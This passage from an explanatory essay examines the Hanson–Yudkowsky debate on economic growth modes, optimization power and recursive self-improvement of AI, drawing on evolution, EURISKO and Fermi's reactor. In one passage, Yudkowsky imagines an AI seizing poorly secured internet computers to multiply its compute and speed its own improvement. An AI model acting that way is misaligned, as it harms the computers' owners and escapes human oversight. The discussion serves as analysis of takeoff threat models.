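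Roodman also found a problem with the data behind Hanson's hunting mode. One of the two population figures for that era, half a million people, comes from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss. Weiss multiplied an inhabited area of 34.5 million square kilometres by 0.28 people per square kilometre, but that gives 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss assumed the paper contained an error. The larger number would be more than twice the population of 10,000 BC, so the mistake may be in the density. Hanson's other figure, from genetics, is an estimate of how many people left descendants, which may be far fewer than were alive.

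Growth in steps and continuous acceleration can also look similar over the long run. If each mode lasts for eight doublings of output and the next grows 150 times as fast, the growth rate rises 150-fold whenever output rises 256-fold. On average, this matches hyperbolic growth with *b* = 0.9. If the current mode took 120 years, the next would take less than ten months and the one after that about two days. As Roodman notes, an endless series of Hanson's revolutions would reach infinity too, but Hanson considers only one more. The two sides mainly disagree about whether growth was steady within each era, and the answer depends on the quality of the early data.

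### Data too poor to decide

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) concluded that the historical data mostly can't settle whether growth came in steps or accelerated continuously. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Among newer archaeological data, including population estimates from radiocarbon dating, the better-founded series were, if anything, slightly at odds with hyperbolic growth. He agreed that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A single change from slow to fast growth fits the data at least as well.

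The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied beneath the post. He accepted the main criticism that, although growth looks faster between AD 1 and 1500 than in the previous ten thousand years, an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population estimate for AD 1 would make the comparison unreliable, and the real error could easily be larger. He thought this mostly leaves people with whatever they believed before seeing the data. In his view, they should have favoured continuous acceleration, because it needs fewer parameters and fits the period after 1500 much better than three exponentials do.

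Christiano also asked why growth would jump at all. He could see a reason for farming. If total food is what people find plus what they farm, growth changes once the farmed part becomes large. For industry, he thought historians had too many explanations. Garfinkel listed several differences between farming and industrial economies, including fossil fuels, schooling, finance and organised research. Christiano answered that many separate causes would normally produce gradual change, unless something made them arrive together. Garfinkel replied that they did arrive within a few centuries of each other, whether or not anyone can explain why.

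Roodman objected that Garfinkel was mostly testing whether *b* equals 1, even though any value above zero leads to infinity. This matters because Garfinkel's regression on population up to 1700 put *b* between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes both steady growth and quite strong acceleration. Roodman still found it plausible that growth had sped up in episodes.

Garfinkel seems right that data from before 1500 can't establish whether output grew in steps or accelerated continuously. Later data are better, but they can't easily distinguish the two accounts either. In Hanson's CES model, the industrial transition takes more than four centuries, so the model also predicts a gradual rise in growth rates throughout the period with the best data. Slow growth since 1960 counts against both accounts, because Hanson's model also predicts that growth should still be speeding up.

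### Growth by constant amounts

A recent finding about total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, fits neither account. Economists usually assume that this productivity grows by a constant percentage, but Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) argue in *Is Growth Additive?* that it grows by a constant amount. If American productivity in 1947 is set to 1, it has since risen by about 0.025 a year. That was 2.5 percent at first but only about 1 percent sixty years later, when the level had reached 2.5, so on this view there was no productivity slowdown to explain.

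One test compared growth by a constant percentage with growth by a constant amount, using American data from 1890 to 2022. Each forecast covered the next ten years and used only the data available at the time. The constant-percentage model started with a weight of 90 percent, but by the end almost all the weight had moved to the constant-amount model, whose forecasts had less than half the average squared error. The constant-amount model also had smaller errors in 22 of 23 countries. Taiwan's productivity rose in nearly a straight line even during its boom, while the evidence for China was ambiguous.

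In the equation above, growth by constant amounts means *b* = −1, so the growth rate halves whenever productivity doubles. This is the opposite of hyperbolic growth. Jones and colleagues also find that the amount added each year sometimes jumps. In the United States, it more than tripled between the 1930s and 1950. For the leading economies, they suggest three periods of linear growth, from 1650 to 1830, from 1830 to 1930, and from 1930 until today.

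This history has steps, but they differ from Hanson's. The breaks of 1830 and 1930 both fall within his single industrial transition, and the American one was far smaller than his jumps of 60-fold or more. The finding does not refute his series, because total output also grows with population and capital. But it does suggest that output can grow steadily without technology improving by a steady percentage.

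### What this means for the next transition

If growth accelerated continuously, Hanson would have no sample of separate growth modes to support his estimated doubling time of weeks, but growth could still become much faster. Cold Takes says that on either account, a world that has sped up before could do so again, whether smoothly or in a jump. It says the case for a future explosion would be somewhat weaker if history consisted of separate modes.

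The two accounts imply different amounts of warning. If the world economy, growing at 3.7 percent a year, returned to a hyperbolic path with *b* = 0.55, the next doublings would take about 16, 11, 7 and 5 years. Output would double about 14 times over roughly half a century before the economy was doubling every month. Hanson's jump could cover the same range of growth rates within a few years.

AI matters to both accounts because it could restore the feedback loop. Richer societies stopped turning extra output into extra people, but they could turn it into machines that do people's work, including research. According to Cold Takes, most mainstream growth models imply explosive growth if AI fully automates both research and the production of goods, and automating research alone would probably be enough. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* concludes more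 modestly that economics gives no good reason to dismiss the possibility of explosive growth this century.

Roodman took into account the objection that new ideas are getting harder to find. On one estimate for the United States, each doubling of technology cuts the progress from a given investment to about an eighth. In his example economy, growth still explodes unless each doubling cuts this progress to less than about 1/500, because the larger economy invests so much more. But this result requires output to feed back into every important input, including labour. The finding that American productivity rose by a roughly constant amount each year is a reason for caution, because measured research effort increased greatly over the same period.

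Bottlenecks are a more serious objection. Hanson's CES formula can describe them if the power *a* is negative, meaning each part of the economy needs the other. Suppose *a* = −1 and the automated part and the rest each have a size of 100. The total is 50. If the automated part then grows without limit, the total rises only to 100, after which the economy can grow no faster than the part that AI has not automated. The argument for an explosion therefore depends heavily on full automation, because a few essential tasks that only people can do might be enough to prevent one.

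Physical limits rule out infinite output, because new ideas take time to spread and the energy reaching the Earth is finite. They are less of an obstacle to a large speed-up. When Roodman added natural resources that growth uses up, his simulated economy still grew explosively, then ran out of resources and collapsed. He hopes this scenario is unrealistic, and notes that the model leaves out how people would change their behaviour.

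### Whether a new mode is visible yet

Productivity figures so far show no sign of a new growth mode. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026), US output per hour rose by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, output per hour would take 33 years to double.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Hanson expects a new mode to begin as a small part of the economy. Suppose a new sector makes up 0.1 percent of output and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3 percent a year.

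| Years from the start | New sector's share of output | Growth of total output over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 5.6% |
| 7 | 9% | 12% |
| 10 | 43% | 45% |

For the first three years, an ordinary good year would hide the effect completely. By the seventh nobody could miss it.

Fast growth in the AI industry would not prove that a new growth mode had begun, since most booming sectors eventually slow to the pace of the economy around them. A sector that kept doubling after reaching several percent of world output would be better evidence, especially if it supplied more and more of its own inputs.

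## Yudkowsky's series: natural selection, brains, culture and AI

Yudkowsky thinks that people who extrapolate from a graph of growth over time are using the wrong graph. He first replied to Hanson with his own account of history in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, a June 2008 post originally titled *Optimization and the Singularity*. There he proposed a graph with no time axis, which plots the search power that goes in against the quality of the designs that come out.

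### Measuring a search in bits

Yudkowsky defines an optimization process as anything that hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. In his example, randomly rearranging a car's atoms would almost never produce something that could travel, let alone travel as well as the car. Natural selection and human minds both produce results that random draws almost never would, but they fit the definition only approximately because neither has perfectly consistent goals.

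*Measuring Optimization Power*, his post of October 2008, turns the idea into a number. Rank all possible outcomes by the goals of the process, count those at least as good as the one it achieved, and divide by the number of all outcomes. If this share is *p*, the optimization power is

log₂(1/*p*) bits

An outcome in the best half is worth at least one bit, one in the best quarter at least two, and each further bit halves the fraction of outcomes that qualify. If someone tries a trillion designs at random and keeps the best, only about one design in a trillion is as good, so the result is worth about 40 bits (log₂(10^12) ≈ 39.9). Another ten bits would take about a thousand times as many tries, because each extra bit doubles the number of tries a random search needs. Yudkowsky would not expect to find anything worth 1,000 bits in a universe that ran on chance alone. That would take about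 10^301 tries, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

A search that builds on its own successes can take far fewer tries than random guessing. If a machine has 40 switches and one perfect setting, guessing whole settings at random takes about a trillion tries. But if each correct switch makes the machine run slightly better, flipping the switches one at a time and keeping the changes that help takes only about 40. The result counts as 40 bits of optimization either way. The faster method fails if the machine doesn't run at all until every switch is right, because then a near miss performs no better than any other wrong setting.

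Bits therefore measure a result and not the effort behind it, which bothered several readers who commented on *Measuring Optimization Power*. One of them compared two tasks that each require a string of ten million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may be the same. Only two strings qualify, so a solution is worth 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must form a sound file of a pleasant song. Many more strings qualify, so the song is worth fewer bits, although it is obviously harder to produce. Yudkowsky answered that the alternating string seems easy only because people see the pattern at once, and that it would be harder to find than the song for a searcher that could only submit whole strings and learn whether they passed.

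That is a consistent answer, but it separates optimization power from what most people mean by intelligence. Another commenter imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and can then achieve more than Einstein. Yudkowsky reserved the word "intelligence" for optimization that is also efficient and works in many domains.

A more serious problem for his history is that hardly anyone can calculate the number of bits. The calculation requires a list of all possible outcomes and a ranking of them, and a different list would give a different answer. Yudkowsky accepts that exact values can't be calculated for the vast majority of real problems, and he treats the formula as an ideal to approximate. In his account of life on Earth, he never gives a figure in bits for a cell or a brain.

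### The part that does the optimizing

Yudkowsky distinguishes the object level, which is what gets improved, from the meta level, which is the process that improves it. Before humans existed, cats and butterflies were on the object level and natural selection was on the meta level. A cat is far more complicated than the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection that produced it. He finds this unsurprising, because the cat is the product of billions of years of optimization, while natural selection started by accident.

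With rare exceptions, genes do not change how natural selection works. A gene for sharper claws improves the cat and may make further improvements possible, but selection acts on new mutations exactly as before. Yudkowsky compares this to someone jumping from island to island, where good islands tend to be near even better ones. The jumper reaches better and better islands, but their ability to jump stays the same.

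Human invention has had the same structure. Each discovery makes others possible, but the scientists who make them have the same brain parts as the first farmers. Science makes a shallow change on the meta level by teaching people how to think. But the person who first worked out Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence, could not rewrite his own brain to follow it. Yudkowsky calls the part that stays fixed a protected level, and he thinks people overlook it because they cannot see it working. The self-help books of the twentieth century could not turn an arbitrary reader into Einstein, whose advantage he attributes to a few minor genetic quirks, and telling a chimpanzee to test its ideas by experiment would achieve even less.

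The protection is less complete than this suggests. Readers of *Life's Story Continues*, Yudkowsky's November 2008 post on early evolution, pointed out that living things affect how evolution works. Animals use their brains to choose mates, so brains help select the genes that build brains. The venom genes of cone snails mutate unusually fast, and if other genes control that rate, the snail's genome affects how it evolves. He had allowed for a handful of exceptions, but there may be many small ones.

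### From blind chance to sex

*The First World Takeover* (Yudkowsky, 2008) begins with about nine billion years in which the only search was by chance. How common something was depended on how easily it formed by accident and how long it lasted. Stars were common because they last, but an unusually long-lived star did not make the next star last any longer. Yudkowsky grants that these chance events were not quite independent, since stars made planets more likely, and planets made pools of complex chemicals more likely.

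One commenter objected that lifeless nature optimizes too, because streams find short paths to the sea and cracks follow the weakest line through a material. The objection is fair against calling this an age without optimization. It is weaker against Yudkowsky's main claim that nothing accumulated, because a river that has cut a good route does not make rivers elsewhere more likely to cut one.

The first replicator changed this. It may have been a short strand of RNA or a ring of chemicals that each helped the next to form. Yudkowsky supposes that its chance of forming was 10^−30. If it then made ten billion copies of itself, an observer would be ten billion times as likely to come across one. He thinks the mistakes in copying mattered far more. A faulty copy tests a nearby design. If it copies itself better than the original, it becomes common, and its own faulty copies then test designs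 near the new one. Like the person flipping switches one at a time, natural selection starts from what has already worked. The number of copies only indicates how well a design copies itself, so Yudkowsky does not measure progress by the quantity of living matter.

He also used the replicator as a warning about extrapolation. An observer who had watched those nine billion years would have had no precedent for it. They might have expected it to fill its pool and stop there, and the suggestion that it would lead to squirrels would have sounded insane. A commenter called Tyrrell pointed out that Yudkowsky's observer could not have imagined the break beforehand, whereas Hanson already expects one and can describe a likely cause, the emulation of human brains. The origin of life shows that a long trend can end without warning, but it is weaker evidence against a forecast that already includes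 a break.

Natural selection itself then improved a few times, always by accident. A cell's boundary kept useful chemicals close to the genes that made them, so those genes got the benefit. It also meant that all the genes inside survived or died together. As a result, genes benefited from cooperating and could specialise. When a reader asked how Yudkowsky knew that this was the purpose of the cell, he conceded that its immediate advantage was probably just to stop chemicals from drifting away.

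DNA separated the storage of information from the chemical work. A molecule that does both needs a shape that suits its task and is easy to copy, and those demands can conflict. DNA also copies more accurately, so a species can hold more information before errors destroy it.

Sex is Yudkowsky's clearest case of a meta-level change because it added a step to the cycle, in which genomes mix before selection acts on the offspring. Two useful mutations that arise in different animals can then combine in one descendant, whereas in an asexual line they must occur in succession. He argues that such changes are rare because a gene that would speed up evolution over a thousand generations still disappears unless it helps its carriers within the next few. Sex must therefore have had some quicker benefit, and Yudkowsky found it plausible that mixing genes helps offspring to resist parasites.

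Yudkowsky was less interested in other milestones. Bodies made of many specialised cells opened up a huge range of new designs, but in his view they barely changed the search process. About the first complex cells he wrote only "Meh, so what." He probably dismissed them too quickly. A later commenter quoted the biologists Nick Lane and William Martin, who argued in 2010 that mitochondria, the structures that supply complex cells with energy, allowed these cells to explore vastly more proteins than bacteria could.

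### From animal brains to AI

What an animal learns is lost when it dies, and each species has a narrow range of skills. Beavers build dams and bees build hives, but neither worked out how to do so from scratch, and neither can learn to build what the other builds. Animal brains therefore added little to what evolution was already doing.

Human brains let people make almost anything, and language let them build on the work of earlier generations. According to Yudkowsky, a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, while natural selection takes millions of years to produce a complex new design.

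He dramatised how hard this was to foresee in *Surprised by Brains*, a dialogue in the collection by Hanson and Yudkowsky. Two observers who have seen natural selection but never an intelligent being argue about the first humans. The Skeptic can imagine that brains might be 50 percent faster than evolution. The Believer expects something more like a thousand times faster, but struggles to say why. The Skeptic's objections are sensible:

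- Animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything of the kind.
- A hand axe is a poor thing beside a dividing cell.
- Brains have no ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins, so it isn't clear how they would make anything complicated.

When the Skeptic demands a mechanism, the Believer suggests abstraction, which the Skeptic calls teleportation. The Believer's idea is that a brain can look at a few designs, work out what makes them good, and skip most of the tests that evolution would have to run.

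The joke is that even the Believer is much too cautious, predicting that in a billion years brains may be able to design a thousand-part machine in as little as a decade. The dialogue shows that reasonable extrapolation can miss by an enormous factor. But Yudkowsky wrote it knowing what had happened, and somebody could write an equally funny scene in which the Skeptic is right about an invention that disappointed everyone.

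The later steps in human history changed how people searched, but not their brains. Yudkowsky doubts that the hundredfold rise in population after farming made thought accumulate a hundred times as fast. He thinks it mattered more that farmers stayed in one place and traded repeatedly, which led to records of debts and then to writing. He also suspects that one lifelong specialist adds more to a subject than a hundred farmers who occasionally think about it. Science then improved the methods that specialists used.

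An AI that understood its own design could change the part that had always stayed the same. If a human engineer invented a better way to store and retrieve memories, it would be one more product, but an AI that invented it could install it in itself and use it in all its later work, including the next redesign. Some things would stay fixed, such as the computer's basic instructions and ultimately the laws of physics, but these play no part in choosing what to try next. A weak AI would gain nothing from this freedom, just as a chimpanzee would gain nothing from being allowed to rewrite its brain. For a stronger AI, the outcome depends on how much each improvement helps with the next.

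### What sets the speed

Yudkowsky explains the speed of a search by three factors:

- **Slope** is how many better designs lie near the current one, and how much better they are.
- **Resources** are what the search has to work with, such as the number of animals in a population or the amount of computing power.
- **Efficiency** is how much search power the process gets out of those resources, which depends on how it works.

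Cells mainly improved the slope, farming added resources, and sex made natural selection more efficient.

Extra resources may help surprisingly little. Yudkowsky guessed that the speed of evolution rises only with the logarithm of population size, if small improvements are common and large ones are exponentially rarer. He said he had not done the mathematics, but the guess holds under simple assumptions. The best of 1,000 such improvements is on average about 7.5 times as large as a typical one, and the best of a million about 14.4 times. If each generation adopted only its best mutation, going from 1,000 useful mutations per generation to a million would not quite double the speed. Once the population is large enough to try every nearby mutation, further growth does not increase the speed.

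He applied this to only one kind of evolution. If human ideas behaved similarly, so that the economy's growth rate rose only with the logarithm of output, growth would still speed up forever, but output would stay finite at every date, unlike in Kremer's theory.

Yudkowsky later divided a thinking being's object and meta levels into five levels, though he admitted that the boundaries were partly arbitrary. His example is a person building a bridge.

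| Level | For the bridge builder | For a self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive: what builds the mind | Natural selection | Programmers, and later the AI itself |
| Cognitive: how the mind works | Circuits in the brain | The AI's basic algorithms |
| Metaknowledge: how to find things out | Science and mathematics | Methods of research, including AI research |
| Knowledge | How gravity works | What it knows about the world and its own design |
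| Object level | The bridge | Any task, including a better algorithm for itself |

A human's work on the bridge has almost no effect on the top two levels, but an AI's work at the bottom level can directly affect the top one.

How much this matters depends on whether human ability comes more from the brain's circuits or from what people know. Hanson was impressed by Cyc, Douglas Lenat's long-running project to give a computer a huge store of common-sense facts. Lenat believed the main obstacle to AI was a lack of content. Hanson pointed out that if clever architecture is overrated, a sudden leap through better architecture is less plausible.

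Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. He argued that if you replaced every English word in it with a random label, you would see that it knew almost nothing about the real world. A trainer could teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs for "Paris", "is the capital of" and "France", but nobody could explain the fact to it. Hanson replied that random labels would ruin a person's ability to hold a conversation too. Yudkowsky's example shows that knowledge is useless without a suitable brain, but not that a better brain would gain much without more knowledge. An AI that had to gather that knowledge slowly would also improve more slowly.

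### Jumps without self-modification

A search can also produce sudden jumps while its meta level stays the same. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) describes two ways this happens.

In a cascade, each improvement makes another one easier to find. Suppose an inventor tries one idea a day. At first only one idea in 1,000 works, but the first success raises the odds to one in 100, and the next raises them to one in ten. The average waits are 1,000 days, 100 days and ten days. An observer would see no progress for nearly three years and then rapid progress, although the inventor worked at the same pace throughout.

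Yudkowsky guesses that something similar separated humans from chimpanzees. Perhaps the ability to model other minds led to better models of one's own mind, which made language possible. Language brought politics, and politics rewarded those who could outwit their rivals. He admits that this order is a guess, since the fossil record can hardly settle it. He argues that natural selection need not have sped up, and says our ancestors "fell up the stairs". Farming led to writing and specialisation in the same way.

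An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a wide range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did for physics. Evolution rarely produces anything similar because it adapts to one problem at a time. Yudkowsky imagines creatures that evolve the ability to add five, and later the ability to add six to odd numbers. Eventually these special cases cover nearly every sum the creatures encounter, so the ability to add in general never gives them enough of an advantage to evolve. Evolution's closest equivalent of an insight may be the ribosome, which can build far more kinds of protein than the first organisms with ribosomes needed.

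Insights could also give one group of AI programmers a sudden lead over another before any machine had improved itself. Yudkowsky expects a further jump once an AI can do AI theory on its own.

### What the theory can predict

Yudkowsky accepted that a jump in the historical record does not show that the search process changed, because cascades and insights can also cause jumps. He denied that innovations must be "meta" to be large, and said that little had happened on the meta level between the first sexual animals and humans, although brains had become far more sophisticated. He also allowed for exponential acceleration without meta-level change, if each new gene or piece of knowledge creates more opportunities for improvement.

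It is also hard to say which changes belong on the meta level, and cells are not the only unclear case. When discussing DNA, Yudkowsky wondered whether any sufficiently drastic change in the available designs should count, and joked that his abstractions were already breaking down. By that standard, the multicellular body would seem to qualify too, but he left it out.

Yudkowsky's predictions about the past are modest. He expects sex to help new adaptations replace old ones faster and to let a species maintain more genetic information. But he can't say whether it should lead to more species or fewer, because it might both speed up evolution and hold a population together. When Hanson objected that a theory needs some connection to data, Yudkowsky replied that the amount of data needed depends on the question. You need a close fit to the record to predict a doubling time, but not to predict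 that nobody will find fossil rabbits from before the first animals. He said he tried to make predictions about AI only when the question looked as easy as the one about fossil rabbits.

The speed of a self-improving AI is probably not such an easy question. Evolutionary theory rules out those rabbits under almost any assumptions about slope, resources and efficiency, but the speed of an AI's progress depends on exactly these factors, and nobody has measured them. They also make Yudkowsky's theory very flexible, because one can explain a slow period by assuming that few good designs were nearby, and a fast one by assuming that many were.

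Yudkowsky called his comparison between Earth's history and a self-improving AI "mere analogic reasoning", good at best for qualitative predictions. But he had one piece of evidence that improvements to a mind need not become ever harder to find. Natural selection acted on our ancestors with roughly constant power, and each step towards the human brain does not seem to have taken exponentially more time. This is some reason to expect that an AI could find further improvements, but the evidence comes from a single line of descent and stops at the human level.

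## What happens when an optimizer improves itself

Yudkowsky thinks that a self-improving AI would close a feedback loop that has been open throughout history. He argued this in two posts from 1 and 2 December 2008, *Recursive Self-Improvement* and *Hard Takeoff*, both in the collection by Hanson and Yudkowsky. He accepted that the loop might achieve nothing, but if it worked, he expected it to take weeks or hours, not years or decades.

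### Spending the interest or reinvesting it

Yudkowsky explains the loop with a bond. Suppose you own $100,000 of bonds that pay 5 percent a year. If you spend the interest, you receive $5,000 every year, and the total you have received, *y*, depends only on how much time has passed:

*y* = *f*(*t*) = 5,000 · *t*

If you use the interest to buy more bonds, each payment depends on how many bonds you already own. Growth now depends on the level reached:

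d*y*/d*t* = *f*(*y*)

Another of his posts from that week, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, works out what happens if you reinvest 80 percent of the interest. If *y* is now the value of your bonds, d*y*/d*t* = 0.8 · 0.05 · *y*, so the bonds grow 4 percent a year. After 50 years they are worth about $739,000.

In Yudkowsky's account, natural selection worked on brains with roughly constant power, and brains improved at a steady or slightly rising pace. Human brains, which by then hardly changed, worked on knowledge and technology. These helped people find more knowledge, so progress was exponential or a little faster. But people never used them to redesign the brain, which stayed a protected level. A self-improving AI would use its knowledge and technology to redesign its own intelligence.

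Suppose researchers of fixed ability double the quality of some technology every two years. Now suppose the technology is the researchers themselves, who work twice as fast after each doubling. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months, so infinitely many would fit into four years. The growth equation has changed from d*y*/d*t* = *m* · *y* to d*y*/d*t* = *m* · *y*², which is hyperbolic growth. Yudkowsky used such equations to explain why he did not expect past trends to continue, but he did not believe that anyone could describe a real AI by solving them.

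An AI that improves itself may not progress quickly. If each improvement leads to too few others, the process stops almost at once. Yudkowsky concluded that a chain of equations describing such improvements, with its output fed back in, should "either flatline or blow up". The AI would improve at a pace people could follow only if returns diminished at just the right rate, a narrow range he called the "soft-takeoff keyhole".

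A reader asked Yudkowsky how he could know the keyhole was small when he had said the details were too complicated to calculate. Yudkowsky answered that you can estimate the size of the gap an asteroid must pass through to hit the Earth without knowing exactly where the asteroid will go. He thought an AI would probably miss human timescales because they are a small part of all possible timescales.

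That is reasonable, but the size of the keyhole depends on how much room for improvement there is. Suppose an AI's ability first doubles in a year, each later doubling takes a fixed multiple of the previous doubling's time, and people can follow the AI's progress as long as a doubling takes between one month and ten years. After ten doublings, when the AI is about a thousand times as able, any multiple between 0.78 and 1.26 meets this test. After twenty doublings, the multiple has to be between 0.88 and 1.12. The keyhole is therefore narrow if a millionfold improvement is possible, but fairly wide if improvement stops at a thousandfold.

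Human work would also set the pace at first. Yudkowsky expected an early AI to stop improving on its own, so programmers would have to keep improving it until its own improvements led to enough further ones. He expected AI theory to produce a jump once the AI could rewrite a standard textbook on the subject in addition to its own code.

### Loops that fizzled, and one that did not

Programmers have built loops of this kind before. An optimizing compiler translates other programs into machine code and makes them run faster. If its author runs it on itself, it normally speeds up once. The faster version then makes exactly the same changes as the original, only sooner, so the gain doesn't compound.

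A compiler can do slightly better if it usually runs out of time before finding every possible speed-up. Suppose the first pass makes it 20 percent faster. It can now search 20 percent more in the same time, so after the next pass it is 24 percent faster than the original, and after that 24.8 percent. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, and the total never exceeds 25 percent.

Douglas Lenat's 1980s program EURISKO was more ambitious. It used rules of thumb to design things such as computer chips and fleets for the space war game Traveller. It also had rules for inventing and changing rules, and it could apply these rules to themselves. For example, it started with the rule of investigating extreme cases and moved on to cases close to the extremes. EURISKO became Traveller champion without having played a human before. But its changes to itself led to fewer and fewer further changes, and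 it eventually stopped improving, even though Lenat helped by weeding out bad rules.

Yudkowsky thought EURISKO had failed because it had only blind variation and simple rules, which were far too weak to find good changes. Lenat blamed a lack of knowledge, so he went on to build Cyc. The failure fits both explanations, but it does show that an optimizer needs more than access to its own rules.

Yudkowsky's example of a loop that did take off is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of further splits that each split causes. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1, but if *k* is below 1, it dies away unless something keeps feeding it. In these terms, the compiler has a *k* of 0.2.

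Fermi had calculated that the pile of uranium and graphite would reach *k* = 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December, with 57 layers in place, his team slowly pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod. The radiation rose and levelled off several times. Then Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the reaction would not level off. The radiation doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing about 16,000-fold, before he stopped the reaction. As *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* points out, *k* was only 1.0006, and at 0.9994 the radiation would have levelled off again.

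*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) adds a detail that matters for AI. About 0.6 percent of the neutrons come out late, after other atoms have decayed. Without them *k* would have been 0.9946, so the reaction depended on the late neutrons and could grow only slowly. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought *k* to 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

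The speed of a loop thus depends on both *k* and how long each cycle takes. An AI could rewrite its software or rent more computers quickly, but a new chip factory takes years to build. If its improvements could sustain themselves only with new factories, growth might eventually be very large, but it would not happen in weeks.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that the comparison with a reactor has limits. Uranium atoms all split in much the same way, but an AI needs a new idea for each improvement to its code, so *k* might fall as the easy ideas run out.

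The amount each improvement helps with the next could also rise. Yudkowsky imagined an AI improving so slowly that its current plans would take 50 years. It then takes over poorly secured computers on the internet, or legally rents a large number of them, and ends up with 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if this makes it only ten times as fast at finding improvements, each one now applies to far more hardware and so helps more with the next. He compared this to adding uranium to a nuclear pile.

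### Older feedback loops

Hanson doubted that the loop was new. He pointed out that many important innovations have let people change things they previously had to accept, and that each such change makes it easier to improve everything else. He asked why Yudkowsky reserved the word "recursive" for changes to the design of a mind. He argued that growth had opened new channels for growth before, but this had very rarely changed the overall growth rate.

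Yudkowsky replied that an AI rewriting its own code is different from farming, which fed more inventors, and that people need to accept this before they can discuss whether the two would behave alike. He compared extrapolating from older feedback loops to applying the gas laws to a gas that has collapsed into a black hole.

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about a 1962 proposal by Douglas Engelbart, who later invented the computer mouse. Engelbart wanted to use computers to make people better at solving problems, including the problem of building better computers. Yudkowsky guessed that using computers this way gave people an advantage of about 10 percent. Hanson asked whether he really thought an office worker with modern computers was only 10 percent more productive than one in the 1950s.

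Yudkowsky answered that an improvement counts only if it helps to produce the next one. Engelbart was right that cutting and pasting text is much easier than retyping it, but the rest of the work of writing happens in the brain, which a mouse cannot redesign. If he overestimated tenfold how much of the work is mechanical, a hoped-for gain of 20 percent shrinks to 2 percent.

Yudkowsky seems right that rewriting a mind would be a new kind of feedback loop, and Hanson is right that we can't infer the loop's strength from its novelty. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" for any chain in which each AI helps to create the next, even if humans still do almost all the work. By that definition, recursive self-improvement is already happening, and the open question is how much each round adds to the next.

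### What human evolution shows about returns

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky asked how much more ability a mind gains when it applies its existing ability to improving itself. He called this the question of "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

Very little may happen when an optimizer improves itself, because many computing problems require exponentially more work for each further gain. Suppose that an AI's ability rises by one point whenever the total work invested in it grows tenfold, and that the number of units of work it does each day equals its ability. If people have already invested 1,000 units to bring it to ability 3, the AI will keep improving, but it will need about seven years to reach ability 4 and another 53 years to reach 5, which is too slow to call an explosion.

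Yudkowsky's main evidence against such steep returns is human evolution. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times, so our ancestors did not need a brain a hundred times as large to become human. Progress also did not take longer and longer. By his dates, about 3.2 million years separate the early hominid *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and only 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans.

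These dates are weak evidence on their own, because the species are arbitrary markers and nobody knows how much ability each interval added. Yudkowsky raised this objection himself and replied that brain sizes, tools and signs of language all seem to have advanced at a steady or slightly rising pace. He also argued that if each advance had been much harder than the last, other species should have had time to catch up, as with poison, which many animals have without any one species being far ahead of the rest.

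He also had a more original argument based on energy. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allows it to do the same work with 19 percent. If extra thinking were of little value, selection should favor using the saved energy elsewhere, so the brain would shrink. Instead, hominid brains grew while their design improved, so better designs must have made additional brain tissue more valuable.

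But evolution rewards reproduction, not intelligence. Yudkowsky makes this argument in *New report*, the post that announced the paper, but warns that brain growth does not directly measure how intelligence increases with brain size. The returns also seem to have had limits, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do.

A more serious problem is that natural selection for intelligence could have become far stronger once hominids competed mainly by outwitting each other. Improvements might then have kept coming at the same pace even as they became much harder to find.

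Yudkowsky accepted in 2013 that selection for intelligence had almost certainly increased, but he thought that genetics limits how far this could have hidden diminishing returns on improvements to the brain. If a mutation gives its carriers a small advantage *s*, meaning they leave 1 + *s* times as many offspring as average, its chance of spreading through a population of *N* is about 2*s*, and spreading takes about 2 · ln(*N*)/*s* generations. With an advantage of 3 percent in a population of 500,000, the chance is 6 percent and spreading takes 875 generations. With an advantage a hundred times smaller, the chance is 0.06 percent and spreading takes about 87,500 generations. At 25 years per generation, that is 2.2 million years, longer than the time since *Homo erectus* appeared. Mutations that improved the brain must therefore have kept giving substantial advantages.

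This argument sets a lower bound on the reproductive advantages, but not on the gains in intelligence that produced them. If people chose the cleverest partner they could find, a tiny gain in intelligence might have brought many more children. Yudkowsky granted that this may have happened to some extent, but thought that finding diminishing returns in the record would take a "baroque interpretation". He is probably right that the record shows no sign of a barrier below the human level, but we can't infer from it how quickly returns diminish above that level.

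### Is engineering like evolution?

Even if brains became steadily easier for evolution to improve, they might not become easier for engineers to improve. Yudkowsky expects engineering to be easier at every stage, because people can plan ahead. Evolution has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel, since half a wheel is no use, but an engineer can imagine the whole wheel before making any of it. If engineers took 80 years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished to see them take another 90 to match modern humans.

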